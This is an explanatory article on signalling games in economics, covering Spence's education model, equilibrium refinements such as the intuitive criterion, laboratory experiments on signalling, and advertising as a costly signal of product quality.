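# Reputation and costly signals in one-shot and repeated games

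## Signalling games: hidden types, costly signals and what an equilibrium reveals

A signalling game models an encounter between two players, one of whom knows something the other does not. The informed player, the sender, has a hidden characteristic called a type, such as a worker's ability or the true value of a company. The sender acts first. The other player, the receiver, observes the action but not the type, then chooses a response that affects both players. An action is a costly signal when the sender gives something up to take it and it may change what the receiver believes about the type. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 3* of a graduate course at MIT, gives as examples a worker who acquires education, an owner who keeps a large share of a company while selling the rest to investors, and a central bank that fights inflation hard today to convince markets that it will do so tomorrow.

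Economists took up such games because hidden quality can make a market fail. In George Akerlof's 1970 account of used cars, buyers who cannot tell good cars from bad ones offer a price based on average quality. Owners of good cars then keep them, which lowers the average further. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked how a seller of something good might avoid this problem by taking an action that a seller of something bad would not find worth copying, with education as his main example. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Markets with Asymmetric Information* (2001), written for the Nobel memorial prize that Akerlof and Spence shared with Joseph Stiglitz, gives the central condition that signalling can succeed only if its cost differs enough among the senders.

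In Spence's solution, the worker studies, and the employer sees the qualification and pays a wage that reflects the worker's ability, all within one encounter. One-shot games therefore often separate good types from bad, and a signal can be informative even when the two sides have no prospect of dealing with each other again. The open question is what the prospect of future dealings adds to this result, and when.

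### Two kinds of worker

*Signalling in a Dynamic Labour Market* (Noldeke and van Damme, 1990) restates Spence's small numerical example as a game with two employers. A worker has productivity 1 (the low type) or 2 (the high type), in the same units as wages, and only the worker knows which. The worker first chooses a level of education t ≥ 0, which costs the low type t and the high type t/2, counting time and effort as well as fees. Education does not affect productivity, a deliberate simplification that leaves signalling as the only reason to study. Both employers observe t and bid for the worker. Competition pushes each bid up to the output the employers expect, and the worker's payoff is the wage minus the cost of education.

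The employers' prior belief is that the worker is a high type with probability p. With no further information, they would pay 1·(1 − p) + 2·p = 1 + p. After seeing the education level, they revise this probability to μ(t) and pay 1 + μ(t).

Bayes' rule governs the revision. Suppose that high types choose a certain level of education with probability h and low types choose it with probability l. An employer who sees that level should then believe that the worker is a high type with probability

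μ = p·h / (p·h + (1 − p)·l).

If p = 1/2 and every high type but only half of the low types choose the level, then μ = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the wage is 5/3. If both types always choose it, μ = p and the employers learn nothing. If only high types choose it, μ = 1.

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium is a combination of strategies and beliefs that meets three conditions. Each type of sender picks the signal that is best for it given how the receiver will respond. The receiver's response to every possible signal is best given the receiver's belief. The beliefs follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule after every signal that some type sends with positive probability. Spence wrote before game theorists had settled on this definition. He described a loop in which employers set wages according to their beliefs, workers choose their education in response to those wages, and employers then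 compare their beliefs with the output of the workers they hire. His equilibrium is a set of beliefs that this loop does not change.

### When the types separate

In a separating equilibrium the two types act differently, so the action reveals the type. A low type who gives herself away earns a wage of 1 however long she has studied, and therefore chooses t = 0. Let the high type choose some positive t and earn 2. Neither type may wish to change places with the other, which gives two incentive constraints:

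- Low type: 1 ≥ 2 − t, so t ≥ 1.
- High type: 2 − t/2 ≥ 1, so t ≤ 2.

Any level from 1 to 2 satisfies both. Below 1, the low type would copy the high type, because it would gain 1 in wages and spend less than that on education. Above 2, even the high type would rather get no education. The least costly level that separates the types is t = 1, where the low type is indifferent about copying and the high type nets 2 − 1/2 = 1.5. Higher levels in this range sort the workers no better and waste resources. At t = 2, the high type nets only 1, the same as the low type.

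Such a level exists because the types' costs differ. If a unit of education costs the low type a and the high type b, the same two constraints put the separating levels between 1/a and 1/b, and the interval shrinks as the costs converge. When the costs are equal, education cannot separate the types, except at the single level where everybody is indifferent, because any wage that draws one type into education also draws in the other. The general requirement, called single crossing, is that a higher type finds a stronger signal less costly, relative to its reward, than a lower type does. The name comes from a diagram of education against wages, in which each type's curves connect the combinations that the worker likes equally well. The low type's curves are steeper, since she needs a raise of 1 to accept another unit of education and the high type needs only 1/2, so a curve of one type can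 cross a curve of the other only once.

Single crossing is necessary but not sufficient for a signal to sort people. The sender must also be able to choose a signal level of the right size, a limit that becomes important in the next section. The difference in signalling costs must also correspond to the quality the receiver cares about. Spence observed that the same characteristic can therefore work as a signal for some jobs and not for others.

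Separation also always leaves low types worse off than if nobody signalled, since they earn 1 instead of 1 + p. High types gain only if they are a minority, because the 1.5 they net at the lowest separating level of education exceeds 1 + p only when p is below 1/2. If exactly half of the workers are high types, they net 1.5 either at that level or with no signalling, and any higher level leaves every worker worse off than if nobody signalled. Still, no individual is acting foolishly, since a high type who stopped studying on her own would be taken for a low type.

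### When they do not

The same workers and costs also support pooling equilibria, in which all types act alike, so their actions reveal nothing about their type. In the simplest one, nobody studies. Employers regard education as uninformative and pay 1 + p regardless of it, so workers gain nothing by studying.

Pooling can also occur at a positive level of education. Suppose employers assume anyone with education below some level t* is a low type, and keep their prior beliefs about anyone who reaches it. Workers who reach t* earn 1 + p, and the rest earn 1. The low type will reach t* if 1 + p − t* ≥ 1, or t* ≤ p, and the high type, whose costs are lower, will then do so as well. With p = 1/2, everyone might study up to level 1/2 to no purpose. Spence concluded that a labour market can sustain "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information", and added that this outcome does not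 even require costs to differ between the types.

A semi-separating equilibrium lies between the two. At least one type randomises, so the action only partly reveals the type. The numbers used above for Bayes' rule give an example. If all of the high types and half of the low types choose t = 2/3, the wage there is 5/3. A low type who chooses it nets 5/3 − 2/3 = 1, exactly what she would earn with no education, so she is willing to randomise.

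With p = 1/2, the outcomes compare as follows.

| Outcome | Low type's education | High type's education | Low type's net payoff | High type's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separating at t = 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Separating at t = 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Pooling at t = 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Pooling at t = 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1.25 |
| Semi-separating at t = 2/3 | 0 or 2/3, with equal odds | 2/3 | 1 | 1.33 |

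### Beliefs after unexpected actions

A theory that allows all five rows, and infinitely many more, predicts very little. The problem comes from signals that nobody sends. Employers can use Bayes' rule to interpret an education level that some workers choose. For a level that no worker chooses, the formula becomes zero divided by zero, and the definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium permits any belief. Yet the equilibrium depends on those beliefs. In the pooling equilibrium at t = 1/2, workers study because they expect an employer to take an uneducated applicant for a low type. No uneducated applicant appears, so employers never find out whether that is correct.

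Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Signalling*, replaces assumed beliefs with small accidents and shows that the accidents the modeller thinks likely determine which pooling equilibria survive. If one worker in a thousand, of either type, cannot get an education, then employers in the wasteful pool, where everyone else studies, meet some uneducated applicants. By Bayes' rule, they infer that these applicants are of average ability, so they no longer threaten them with a low wage, and the pool collapses. If instead one worker in a thousand, regardless of type, gets a free education, then an educated applicant is also of average ability in the pool where nobody else studies, and that pool survives.

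Cho and Kreps (1987), in *Signaling Games and Stable Equilibria*, restricted what the receiver can believe after a signal that nobody sends in equilibrium, based on which types could have a motive to send it. Under their intuitive criterion, the receiver should rule out any type that would do worse by sending the signal than in the equilibrium, even if the receiver drew the conclusion most favourable to the sender. The equilibrium fails if some remaining type would then gain by sending the signal.

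This reasoning rules out a separating equilibrium at t = 1.6, where the high type nets 1.2. If a worker instead chooses t = 1.2, employers should conclude that she is a high type and pay 2, because a low type could earn at most 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 that way, less than the 1 she gets for doing nothing. The high type would then net 1.4, so she prefers the shorter course. The same argument rules out every separating level above 1.

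Pooling equilibria fail as well. When nobody studies and p = 1/2, everyone earns 1.5. A worker who deviates to t = 0.8 could net at most 1.2 as a low type but 1.6 as a high type, so employers should infer that the worker is a high type, and high types will therefore deviate. For a pool at any level t*, the signals that work in this way lie between t* + (1 − p) and t* + 2(1 − p). This interval is non-empty for every p below 1. A similar deviation rules out equilibria with partial mixing.

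Only separation at t = 1 survives. A low type would choose a level below 1 if it brought the high wage, so employers can still suspect low types there and pay 1. A level above 1 costs the high type more without raising the wage. Economists call this the Riley outcome, after *Informational Equilibrium* (Riley 1979), which derives it differently. In that paper, employers compete by making offers, and each considers how rivals might react. An employer might profitably disrupt the separating offers with one that attracts both types. But *Silver Signals* (Riley 2001), a survey of the field, explains that a rival can always respond with an offer that draws away only the better workers and leaves the first employer with a loss. An employer who foresees this response does not make the offer to both types.

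The selected outcome is strange in that the lowest separating level of education does not depend on how many low types there are. If one worker in a hundred is a low type, the other ninety-nine still each spend 1/2 on education and net 1.5, even though everyone would earn 1.99 if both types pooled without education. Sanford Grossman and Motty Perry based an objection on such cases in 1986. Suppose that a worker acquires a trace of education, and that employers consider that both types might do this. They would pay close to 1.99, which would make both types better off, so the belief would confirm itself. In the two-type example, this deviation breaks the Riley outcome whenever p exceeds 1/2. Riley found it hard to accept Cho and Kreps's argument without also accepting this one, and concluded that a credible equilibrium will not always exist.

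Another weakness of the intuitive criterion is that it no longer singles out one equilibrium when there are three or more types. It rules out the lowest type as the source of a deviation only if the deviation would be unattractive to her even at the highest type's wage. But a middling type who makes the same move can count only on a middling wage, which may not make the move worthwhile. Under a stricter test, D1, receivers attribute an unexpected signal to the type that would gain from it under the widest range of responses, which restores a single equilibrium for any number of types. A further objection, usually credited to Stiglitz, is that the criterion treats a deviation as an implicit speech by the sender ("I would not have done this if I were a low type"), and that if players can make such speeches, the speeches belong in the game. Wolitzky describes one reply, by Daniel Clark and Drew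 Fudenberg, who derive beliefs from a population of players still learning how others respond. Because learners experiment, receivers see unexpected signals and find out who sends them. In games like Spence's, where all types value a wage alike, this approach leads to the same outcomes as D1.

With two types and no upper limit on education, least-cost separation is a reasonable benchmark for a single encounter, and it is most reliable when high types are a minority.

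### One encounter or many

In a one-shot game, one player sends a signal, the other responds, and nothing either player learns affects later payoffs. Spence confined his paper to something close to this case. His employer stays in the market and learns from successive waves of applicants, but each applicant enters the market too rarely to make building a reputation for honest signalling worthwhile. In his account, the signal's cost makes it credible, as a reputation would for someone who trades often. Riley makes a related point about developed markets, where most sellers trade too rarely to benefit from building a reputation.

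Repeated play means that the same players, or others who can observe past rounds, play the game again. The horizon is the number of interactions still to come. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight a player puts on a payoff one period later, so a payoff of 1 in each of N periods is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … + δ^(N−1) today. With δ = 0.9 and three periods, this is 2.71. In this literature, reputation means the receiver's current belief about the sender's type, formed from past play. It is the μ of the one-shot game carried forward, with each round's revised belief serving as the prior for the next. Time can also enter through the signal itself. A course of study lasts for years, for example, and an employer might make an offer halfway through. A later section covers this case.

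A longer horizon does not by itself make a signal more revealing. Suppose the worker buys education once and then works for three periods, with δ = 0.9, for employers who never observe output and never revise the wage. Passing for a high type is now worth 2.71 to either type, up from 1. The low type's constraint becomes t ≥ 2.71 and the high type's t ≤ 5.42. The types can still separate, but this takes 2.71 times as much education as in the one-period case. If schools offered at most two units, the types could no longer separate fully. Further dealings help the receiver tell the types apart only if they add something this example leaves out, such as results the employer can see or a future that is worth more to one type than to the other.

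## When a single encounter pools types or leads them to randomise

In the worker example, the types separate because some level of education is worth its cost to the high type but not to the low type. Such a level may not exist if education costs everyone the same, if the wage at stake is so large that low types will also study for it, or if schools do not offer enough education. In some of these cases, all types act alike. In others, only a fraction of the low types copy the high types, which leaves the receiver better informed than before but still unsure.

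### Equal costs and oversized prizes

A signal that costs every worker the same cannot separate the types unless every worker is indifferent between sending it and not. For example, a certificate that costs everyone 0.4 attracts both types if it adds more than 0.4 to the wage and neither if it adds less. This argument also assumes that both types receive the same reward, and the next section covers signals that cost both types the same but reward one type more.

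A large prize can also prevent types from separating, even when the signal costs them different amounts. In an example from Rasmusen, half of the workers have high ability, education is a yes-or-no choice, and it costs a worker 8 divided by her output. Low types produce 2 and high types 5.5, so education costs them 4 and about 1.45 respectively. The prize for passing as a high type is a wage increase of 3.5, which lies between the two costs, so only high types study. If the high type's output rises to 12, her cost falls to 0.67 and the gap between the costs widens, but the prize grows to 10. If only high types studied, a low type who also studied would net 12 − 4 = 8 instead of 2, so the types cannot separate.

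Two pools remain, both with the average wage of 7. Nobody studies in one, while everybody studies in the other because employers would take an uneducated worker for a low type and pay her 2. When everybody studies, low types net 3 and high types 6.33. The tests described in the previous section give different predictions about which pool to expect. In the pool without education, a high type would gain by studying if it brought a wage above 7.67, but a low type would gain only if it brought more than 11. Under D1, employers therefore attribute education to high types, and this pool breaks up, leaving the wasteful one where everybody studies. But if a few workers of both types are unable to get an education, as in Rasmusen's accidents, the wasteful pool breaks up instead.

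Separation fails in this example because the only available course is too short. A course of two and a half units would restore it, since it would cost the low type 10, enough to deter her, and the high type only 1.67.

### A signal with an upper limit

Noldeke and van Damme work out what happens when education cannot exceed a limit L. As before, workers produce 1 or 2, with education costs of t and t/2 respectively. Separation requires t = 1, so any limit below 1 rules it out. Suppose a quarter of the workers are high types (p = 1/4) and L = 1/2.

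If only high types studied to the limit, employers would pay 2 to workers who did, and a low type could net 1.5 by joining them. If every low type joined them, the wage would drop to 1.25 and each low type would net 0.75, less than the 1 she gets without education. So some low types must study to the limit while others get no education, which requires both choices to give them the same net payoff. This means 1 + μ − L = 1, or μ = L, where μ is the employers' belief that a worker at the limit is a high type.

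Let q be the probability that a low type studies to the limit. All high types do, so Bayes' rule gives μ = p / (p + (1 − p)·q). Setting this equal to L and solving for q gives

q = p·(1 − L) / (L·(1 − p)).

In the example, q = (1/4 · 1/2) / (1/2 · 3/4) = 1/3.

We can check this with 100 workers. All 25 high types study to the limit, and so do 25 of the 75 low types. Half of the educated workers are therefore high types, so employers believe an educated worker is a high type with probability 1/2 and pay a wage of 1.5. A low type who studies nets 1.5 − 0.5 = 1, the same as she earns without education. A high type nets 1.5 − 0.25 = 1.25 and strictly prefers to study. Employers break even on both groups, since average output is 1.5 among the educated and 1 among the other 50. No worker gains by stopping partway, provided employers assume that anyone who does so is a low type. That belief is reasonable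 because a low type would stop partway for a lower wage than a high type would.

This is a semi-separating equilibrium. A worker without education is certainly a low type, while a worker with education is a high type with probability 1/2, up from 1/4. As the limit falls, more low types copy the high types, until all of them do at L = p. Below that point the types pool completely, with everyone studying to the limit and earning a wage of 1 + p. A low type then nets 1 + p − L, which is at least 1.

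| Limit on education (p = 1/4) | Low types who study to the limit | Wage at the limit | Low type's net payoff | High type's net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 3/4 | 1 in 9 | 1.75 | 1 | 1.375 |
| 1/2 | 1 in 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 1.25 |
| 1/4 | All | 1.25 | 1 | 1.125 |
| 1/10 | All | 1.25 | 1.15 | 1.2 |

A limit does not necessarily save resources. Without one, the high types spend 1/2 each, which averages 0.125 across all workers. With a limit of 1/2, the high types spend less, but the low types who copy them raise the average to 0.1875. In this example, only a limit below 1/7 reduces total spending.

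The previous section's semi-separating equilibrium, at t = 2/3, did not survive the intuitive criterion because a high type could prove herself by studying a little longer. A limit on studying removes that option, but it also weakens the criterion. In the pool where nobody studies, everyone earns 1.25. A worker could prove that she is not a low type only by studying for more than 0.75, because only then would a low type lose by studying as long, even if it raised her wage to 2. A limit of 1/2 makes this impossible, so the pool survives. Noldeke and van Damme rule it out with a stricter test, equivalent to D1 in this game. The prediction of partial copying therefore depends on the stricter test. In this instance nobody benefits from the signalling, since high types net 1.25 with or without it and low types lose 0.25.

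### What it means to randomise

A low type who is indifferent between studying and not studying would be equally happy with any probability of studying. The probability must be 1/3 for employers to hold the beliefs that make her indifferent. This is easier to see when the receiver has only two responses, because then both sides randomise.

Suppose a job is worth 1 to either type of applicant, and a signal costs a low type 0.6 and a high type 0.2. The employer gains 1 by hiring a high type and loses 1 by hiring a low type, and a quarter of applicants are high types. In the semi-separating equilibrium, all high types and a third of low types send the signal. An applicant who sends it is therefore equally likely to be either type, so the employer is indifferent about hiring. She hires 60% of those who send it, which gives a low type an expected gain of 0.6. This equals the signal's cost, so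 low types are indifferent about sending it.

Counterintuitively, low types copy just as often if the signal's cost to them rises to 0.8, but the employer then hires 80% of those who signal. The rate of copying changes only with the employer's stakes or the share of high types. If the employer loses 3 instead of 1 from a bad hire, she must believe with probability at least 3/4 that a signaller is a high type before she will hire, and only one low type in nine copies. The chain-store game, covered in the later section on how weak types imitate strong ones, has the same two-sided balance.

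In 1973 John Harsanyi offered an interpretation of mixed equilibria, now known as purification, in which nobody needs to randomise. Payoffs vary slightly from person to person, and nobody can observe anyone else's variation. If the limit is again 1/2, but low types' costs per unit of education are spread evenly from 0.99 to 1.01 instead of all being exactly 1, almost every low type has a definite best choice. The 33.6% of low types with costs below roughly 0.997 study, and the rest do not. As the range narrows, this share approaches 1/3. Employers, who cannot see individual costs, face the same odds as if each low type had randomised. Harsanyi showed that mixed equilibria have this interpretation in almost every game.

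Purification also settles the case of the certificate that costs everyone the same. If individual costs vary slightly, with the same distribution among high and low types, the same share of each type buys the certificate at any wage premium. Employers therefore learn nothing from it and pay no premium, so nobody buys it.

Randomised actions therefore inform the receiver only when the types choose them at different rates. With the limit of 1/2, high types always study and low types do so a third of the time, so employers' belief that an educated worker is a high type rises from 1/4 to 1/2. If a third of each type studied out of interest in the subject, employers would see both educated and uneducated workers, but their belief would stay at 1/4 for both. Seeing different actions therefore does not prove that the actions reveal anything, which also matters for the randomised investment by competing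 experts in a later section.

### Laboratory tests

Experimenters usually test one-shot signalling by having people play the game many times with anonymous partners who change from round to round. Players gain experience, often in both roles, but they cannot build a reputation because their next partner does not know who they are.

*Job-market signaling and screening* (Kübler, Müller and Normann, 2008) reports an experiment at Royal Holloway, University of London, in which 63 people played a version of Spence's game over 48 rounds. A worker's ability was 10 or 50 with equal probability. Investing in education cost the low type 45 and the high type 9. Two or three employers saw whether the worker had invested and then bid for her. The game has a separating equilibrium, with wages of 10 and 50, and a pooling equilibrium in which nobody invests and the wage is 30. Only the separating equilibrium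 satisfies the intuitive criterion.

| | Two employers, all rounds | Two employers, final rounds | Three employers, all rounds | Three employers, final rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low types who invested | 10% | 0% | 11% | 8% |
| High types who invested | 60% | 65% | 72% | 83% |
| Average wage without investment | 14.9 | 13.6 | 26.0 | 19.8 |
| Average wage with investment | 27.9 | 29.4 | 39.0 | 40.9 |

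Investment was clearly informative, and became more so as the players gained experience. In the opening rounds, investors earned a premium of only 6.3 points with two employers and 1.4 with three, less than even the high type's cost of 9. By the end, the premium had risen to 15.8 with two employers and 21.1 with three. Kübler and colleagues think the early losses permanently discouraged some high types from investing, which would explain why separation remained incomplete.

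Wages are a poor guide to what employers had learned. In the final rounds with two employers, everyone who invested was a high type, yet investors' average wage was about 29 rather than 50. Adding a third employer raised wages for both investors and non-investors without significantly changing how often workers invested, so weak competition probably explains much of the shortfall.

Kübler and colleagues also classified each result as separating, pooling or neither, allowing some distance from the exact predictions. In the final rounds, 53% of results were separating with two employers and 54% with three, while 4% and 18% were pooling. The 53% overstates the support for the theory, because nearly all of it consists of low types who did not invest and received a low wage. High types with two employers rarely got the reward that theory predicts. In a second version, the employers posted their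 wages before the worker chose, which removes the pooling equilibrium and leaves only the separating one. Yet separating results were rarer than in the first version, at 43% with two employers and 39% with three, and pooling results were more common, at 25% and 50%.

*Signaling in Deterministic and Stochastic Settings* (Jeitschko and Normann, 2011) reports an experiment with 160 people in Bonn that varied whether high types were in the majority and whether the receiver saw the signal perfectly. A worker chose an effort level in a test. The ideal effort was 40 for low types and 50 for high types, and moving d units away from the ideal cost d²/2 points. A job was worth 100 points to either type. The manager saw the test result and earned 100 points for hiring a high type or turning down a low type.

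A low type would choose effort as high as 54.1 to get the job, because the extra effort of 14.1 lowers her payoff by the full 100 points. A high type must therefore choose 54.1 to set herself apart. But if two thirds of workers are high types, a manager who cannot tell the types apart will hire everyone. Both types can then choose 50, and the high type gets the job at her ideal effort. The intuitive criterion rules out neither this pool nor separation. Jeitschko and Normann predict the pool, using reasoning similar to Grossman and Perry's objection, discussed in the previous section, to costly separation when high types are common.

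In the noisy version, the manager saw effort plus a random error with a standard deviation of 5. Any effort could then produce any result, so Bayes' rule always determines her beliefs. The noise also removes the pool, because if the manager expected both types to make the same effort, she would ignore the result, and the workers would return to their different ideal efforts of 40 and 50. This reasoning works only when the types have different ideal efforts. In Spence's game both types would ideally get no education, so noise alone would not remove the pool in which nobody studies.

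The table compares the predicted average efforts with those in the last 20 of 40 rounds.

| Share of high types | Noise | Predicted effort, low and high type | Observed effort, low and high type | Predicted gap | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | No | 40.0 and 54.1 | 44.3 and 51.6 | 14.1 | 7.2 |
| 1/3 | Yes | 42.5 and 55.0 | 45.2 and 52.8 | 12.5 | 7.6 |
| 2/3 | No | 50.0 and 50.0 | 46.9 and 51.0 | 0 | 4.0 |
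| 2/3 | Yes | 48.0 and 54.0 | 45.7 and 51.5 | 6.0 | 5.8 |

The gap was smallest where theory predicts pooling, but no condition produced complete pooling or complete separation. In the condition with predicted pooling, 65% of high types and 52% of low types chose exactly 50. Managers in that condition hired 86% of high types and only 47% of low types, although the theory predicts they would hire everyone. The evidence that noise reduces pooling is suggestive at best, since it comes from comparing four groups of players with four others (p = 0.057). The theory also predicts that under noise the rarer type moves further from her ideal effort. This prediction failed in absolute terms, because low types moved further in every group.

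Overall, behaviour matched the theory more closely with noise than without it. Jeitschko and Normann suggest this is because the noisy model already includes hiring mistakes, while the model without noise does not allow for them. Workers' mistakes also had little effect on their own payoffs. Given how managers actually behaved, the average efforts gave workers an expected payoff at most 5.6% below that of the best choice.

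In both experiments, play leaned towards separation when high types could gain from it. In the job-market game, a high type nets 41 by separating and 30 by pooling. In Bonn, where two thirds of the types were high, a high type could not gain by separating, and the types behaved more alike. *Pooling, Separating, and Semiseparating Equilibria in Financial Markets* (Cadsby, Frank and Maksimovic, 1990) found a stronger version of this tendency among firms that knew more about their own value than investors did and could sell shares to fund a project. When theory allowed pooling, separation and semi-separation, only the more efficient pooling outcome appeared.

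### How behaviour changes with experience

Experiments on limit pricing followed players for longer. A monopolist chooses how much to produce, and only she knows whether her production costs are low (efficient) or high (inefficient). A potential competitor sees her output and decides whether to enter the market, which is profitable only against an inefficient monopolist. The efficient monopolist is the high type, and high output is her costly signal. *Learning and Transfer in Signaling Games* (Cooper and Kagel 2004) used outputs from 1 to 7. Without the threat of entry, an inefficient monopolist would choose 2 and an efficient one 4. An inefficient monopolist would earn more by producing 2 and facing a competitor than by producing 6 or 7, even if the higher output kept the competitor out.

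The two types were equally likely, and Cooper and Kagel varied what the competitor could earn. In one treatment, a competitor who could not tell the types apart would expect to earn less by entering than by staying out, so pooling could deter entry. In the first 12 games, 47% of inefficient monopolists' choices were outputs of 3 to 5, which imitate or outdo the efficient type. In the last 12 games of the 36-game session, this share was 63%, mostly at exactly 4. By the end of this treatment, after many players had returned for further sessions, 60% of inefficient monopolists' choices and 90% of efficient monopolists' choices were at 4, and competitors entered after fewer than 8% of these choices. Pooling was still incomplete, because some inefficient monopolists chose outputs that revealed their type.

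In the other treatment, entering against an average monopolist was profitable, so complete pooling could not last. The early games still looked similar, and separation took dozens of games to develop. Inefficient monopolists first imitated efficient ones by raising their output to 4. Competitors began to enter more often at that output, and only then did efficient monopolists raise their output above 4 to distinguish themselves. Just 8.5% of efficient monopolists' choices were above 4 in the first 12 games. The share was 40% in the first 12 games of a second session about a week later, and the vast majority by the end of that session.

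Cooper, Garvin and Kagel reported the same sequence in 1997 in *Signalling and Adaptive Learning in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*. They also found that when both pooling and separating equilibria exist, the history of play determines which one emerges. Jeitschko and Normann saw the sequence unfold faster in their treatment with no noise and few high types. Within about 20 rounds, low types copied the high types' effort, high types responded by working harder, and low types fell back.

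The intuitive criterion assumes that receivers work out immediately which signals a low type would never send. Real players take time to do this, and how much time depends on how the game is presented. In *Adaptive Learning vs. Equilibrium Refinements in an Entry Limit Pricing Game*, Cooper, Garvin and Kagel found that separation was faster and more likely when players could easily see that certain outputs are never profitable for an inefficient monopolist. How easily players can see this should make no difference under the criterion, or in a model where players learn only from experience. The results fit better with a model in which some players recognise the unprofitable outputs and reason from them. The handbook chapter *Learning in Entry Limit Pricing Games* (2008) repeats this conclusion.

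Some of what players learn carries over to new incentives. Cooper and Kagel took players who had learned to pool and changed the competitors' payoffs so that pooling would no longer deter entry. Just before the change, 5.2% of efficient monopolists' output choices were above 4. In the next 12 games the share was 25.7%, three times the share among beginners in the same game. These players had hardly ever used high output as a signal, so habit cannot explain the jump. Using a statistical model, Cooper and Kagel attribute it to players who anticipate how competitors will react. They estimate that such players make up 19% of beginners and 32% of experienced players.

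There is much less evidence that people randomise as the theory describes. Cooper and Kagel's second treatment has a semi-separating equilibrium in which efficient monopolists always choose output 5 and inefficient ones choose it one time in five. They think this equilibrium partly explains their data, because output 5 became popular among experienced efficient monopolists, but most of the change they describe is learning. In the job-market experiment, almost all low types made the same choice while high types were divided. This is the reverse of the capped-education equilibrium, and the game has no semi-separating equilibrium. Average rates also cannot show whether individuals randomise. An investment rate of 65% among high types could mean that each of them invests about two thirds of the time, or that about two thirds of them always invest and the rest never do. Under Harsanyi's interpretation,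 both patterns are equally consistent with a mixed equilibrium.

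## Repeat business: when the same expense pays back only for the better type

Employers learn nothing from a certificate that costs every worker the same and brings every worker the same reward. An equal expense can still reveal quality when the rewards differ. A television campaign costs the maker of a poor product as much as the maker of a good one, and it may bring each the same number of first-time customers. But more of the good product's customers come back, so the campaign may pay for itself only if the product is good.

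Phillip Nelson made this argument in *Advertising as Information* (1974). He distinguished search goods, whose quality buyers can inspect before they pay, from experience goods, whose quality they discover only through use. Any seller of an experience good can claim that it is excellent, and buyers have reason to ignore the claim because they cannot check it before paying. Nelson proposed that buyers could instead infer quality from how much the seller spent on advertising. Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Price and Advertising Signals of Product Quality*, illustrate this with the launch of Diet Coke. The commercial showed a packed concert hall, a very long chorus line and a row of highly paid celebrities. Viewers could learn little from it except that the drink existed and that the campaign had been very expensive.

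Bagwell (2003) explains in *The Economic Analysis of Advertising* that, in Nelson's own version, advertising revives people's memories of a product, which brings back more customers if the product was good. Later models leave out memory. In them, advertising leads to a first purchase, and the customer's experience determines whether they buy again.

### The payback condition

Suppose a firm launches a product that is either good or poor, and can spend A on advertising. The advertising contains no facts and does not make the product more attractive, so it affects sales only through what buyers infer from the expense. Economists call such advertising dissipative. If buyers infer that the product is good, they buy it, and the firm earns a margin (its revenue minus its production costs) in the first period. They then know the quality, and buy again in each remaining period only if the product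 is good. If buyers infer at the outset that the product is poor, they buy nothing.

Let m_L be the poor product's margin per period, m_H the good product's margin, N the number of periods and δ the discount factor. Two constraints must hold for advertising to separate the types:

- Poor product: m_L − A ≤ 0, so A ≥ m_L.
- Good product: m_H·(1 + δ + … + δ^(N−1)) − A ≥ 0, so A ≤ m_H·(1 + δ + … + δ^(N−1)).

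The expense must therefore be more than a poor product earns before buyers learn its quality, but less than a good product earns over the whole relationship. Here buyers learn after one period. A later section covers slower learning, which gives the seller of a poor product more time to recover the expense.

With a margin of 10 for both products and only one period, A would have to be at least 10 and at most 10, so only A = 10 meets both constraints, and it leaves both firms indifferent about advertising. With five periods and δ = 0.9, the good product earns 10 × 4.0951 = 40.95 in present value, while the poor one still earns 10. Any expense between 10 and about 41 separates them.

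A longer horizon helps here because buyers can observe the product's quality, so extra periods raise only the good firm's reward. When employers never saw a worker's output, extra periods raised both types' rewards alike. The advertising costs both types the same, but it satisfies single crossing because that cost is smaller relative to the good firm's reward than to the bad firm's.

The smallest expense that separates the two types is 10, which leaves the good firm with 30.95. Spending 40 would also separate them, but would leave the good firm with only 0.95. The intuitive criterion rules out the larger expense because a poor firm would lose by spending anything above 10. But the criterion does not always rule out pooling. If buyers would try a product of average quality at the same price, a good firm could earn the full 40.95 without advertising. It could not gain by proving its quality,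 and neither type would advertise.

Buyers of the same product may also have different experiences. Suppose that the good product satisfies 80% of its buyers and the poor one 20%, and that only satisfied buyers return. Over the five periods, the poor product then earns 10 × (1 + 0.2 × 3.0951) = 16.2 and the good one 10 × (1 + 0.8 × 3.0951) = 34.8. The range of separating expenses shrinks from both ends, and it disappears if the two products satisfy equal shares of their buyers.

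### When poor products are cheaper to make

Nelson's argument works only if the two products have similar margins. Richard Schmalensee challenged this assumption in 1978, in *A Model of Advertising and Product Quality*. Good products often cost more to make. When they do, and both products sell at the same price, the poor product earns more on each sale. A first sale may then be worth more to its maker than to the good product's maker, even without repeat business.

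Suppose the price in the example is 40, and the good product costs 30 to make while the poor one costs 10. The good product's margin is still 10, but the poor one's is now 30, so an expense must exceed 30 to deter the poor firm.

| Periods (δ = 0.9) | Good product's total earnings | Separating expenses if the poor product's margin is 10 | Separating expenses if the poor product's margin is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
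| 1 | 10.0 | Only 10, with both types indifferent | None |
| 2 | 19.0 | 10 to 19.0 | None |
| 3 | 27.1 | 10 to 27.1 | None |
| 4 | 34.4 | 10 to 34.4 | 30 to 34.4 |
| 5 | 41.0 | 10 to 41.0 | 30 to 41.0 |

With the larger margin, separation requires at least four periods. Three are too few because the good product then earns only 27.1, which is less than 30, while over five periods it earns about 41. To separate over five periods, the good firm must now spend at least 30 instead of 10, which cuts its net earnings from 30.95 to 10.95 although its own product has not changed.

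A longer horizon cannot always make up for the difference in margins. Even if the relationship never ends, the good product earns at most m_H/(1 − δ). This limit is 100 when δ = 0.9 but only 25 when δ = 0.6, which is too little to deter a poor firm with a margin of 30. Here both types have the same discount factor, which buyers know. The next section considers senders whose patience is hidden.

Schmalensee showed that poor products can be advertised more heavily than good ones if buyers respond to advertising and poor products are enough cheaper to make. As he acknowledged, his buyers are not rational, because they respond favourably to something that indicates poor quality. Buyers who understood the firms' incentives would ignore the advertising, and no firm would pay for it. In 1984 Richard Kihlstrom and Michael Riordan presented a two-period model with rational buyers. Bagwell reports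 that advertising in this model can still signal high quality when poor products are cheaper to make, provided the cost advantage is modest.

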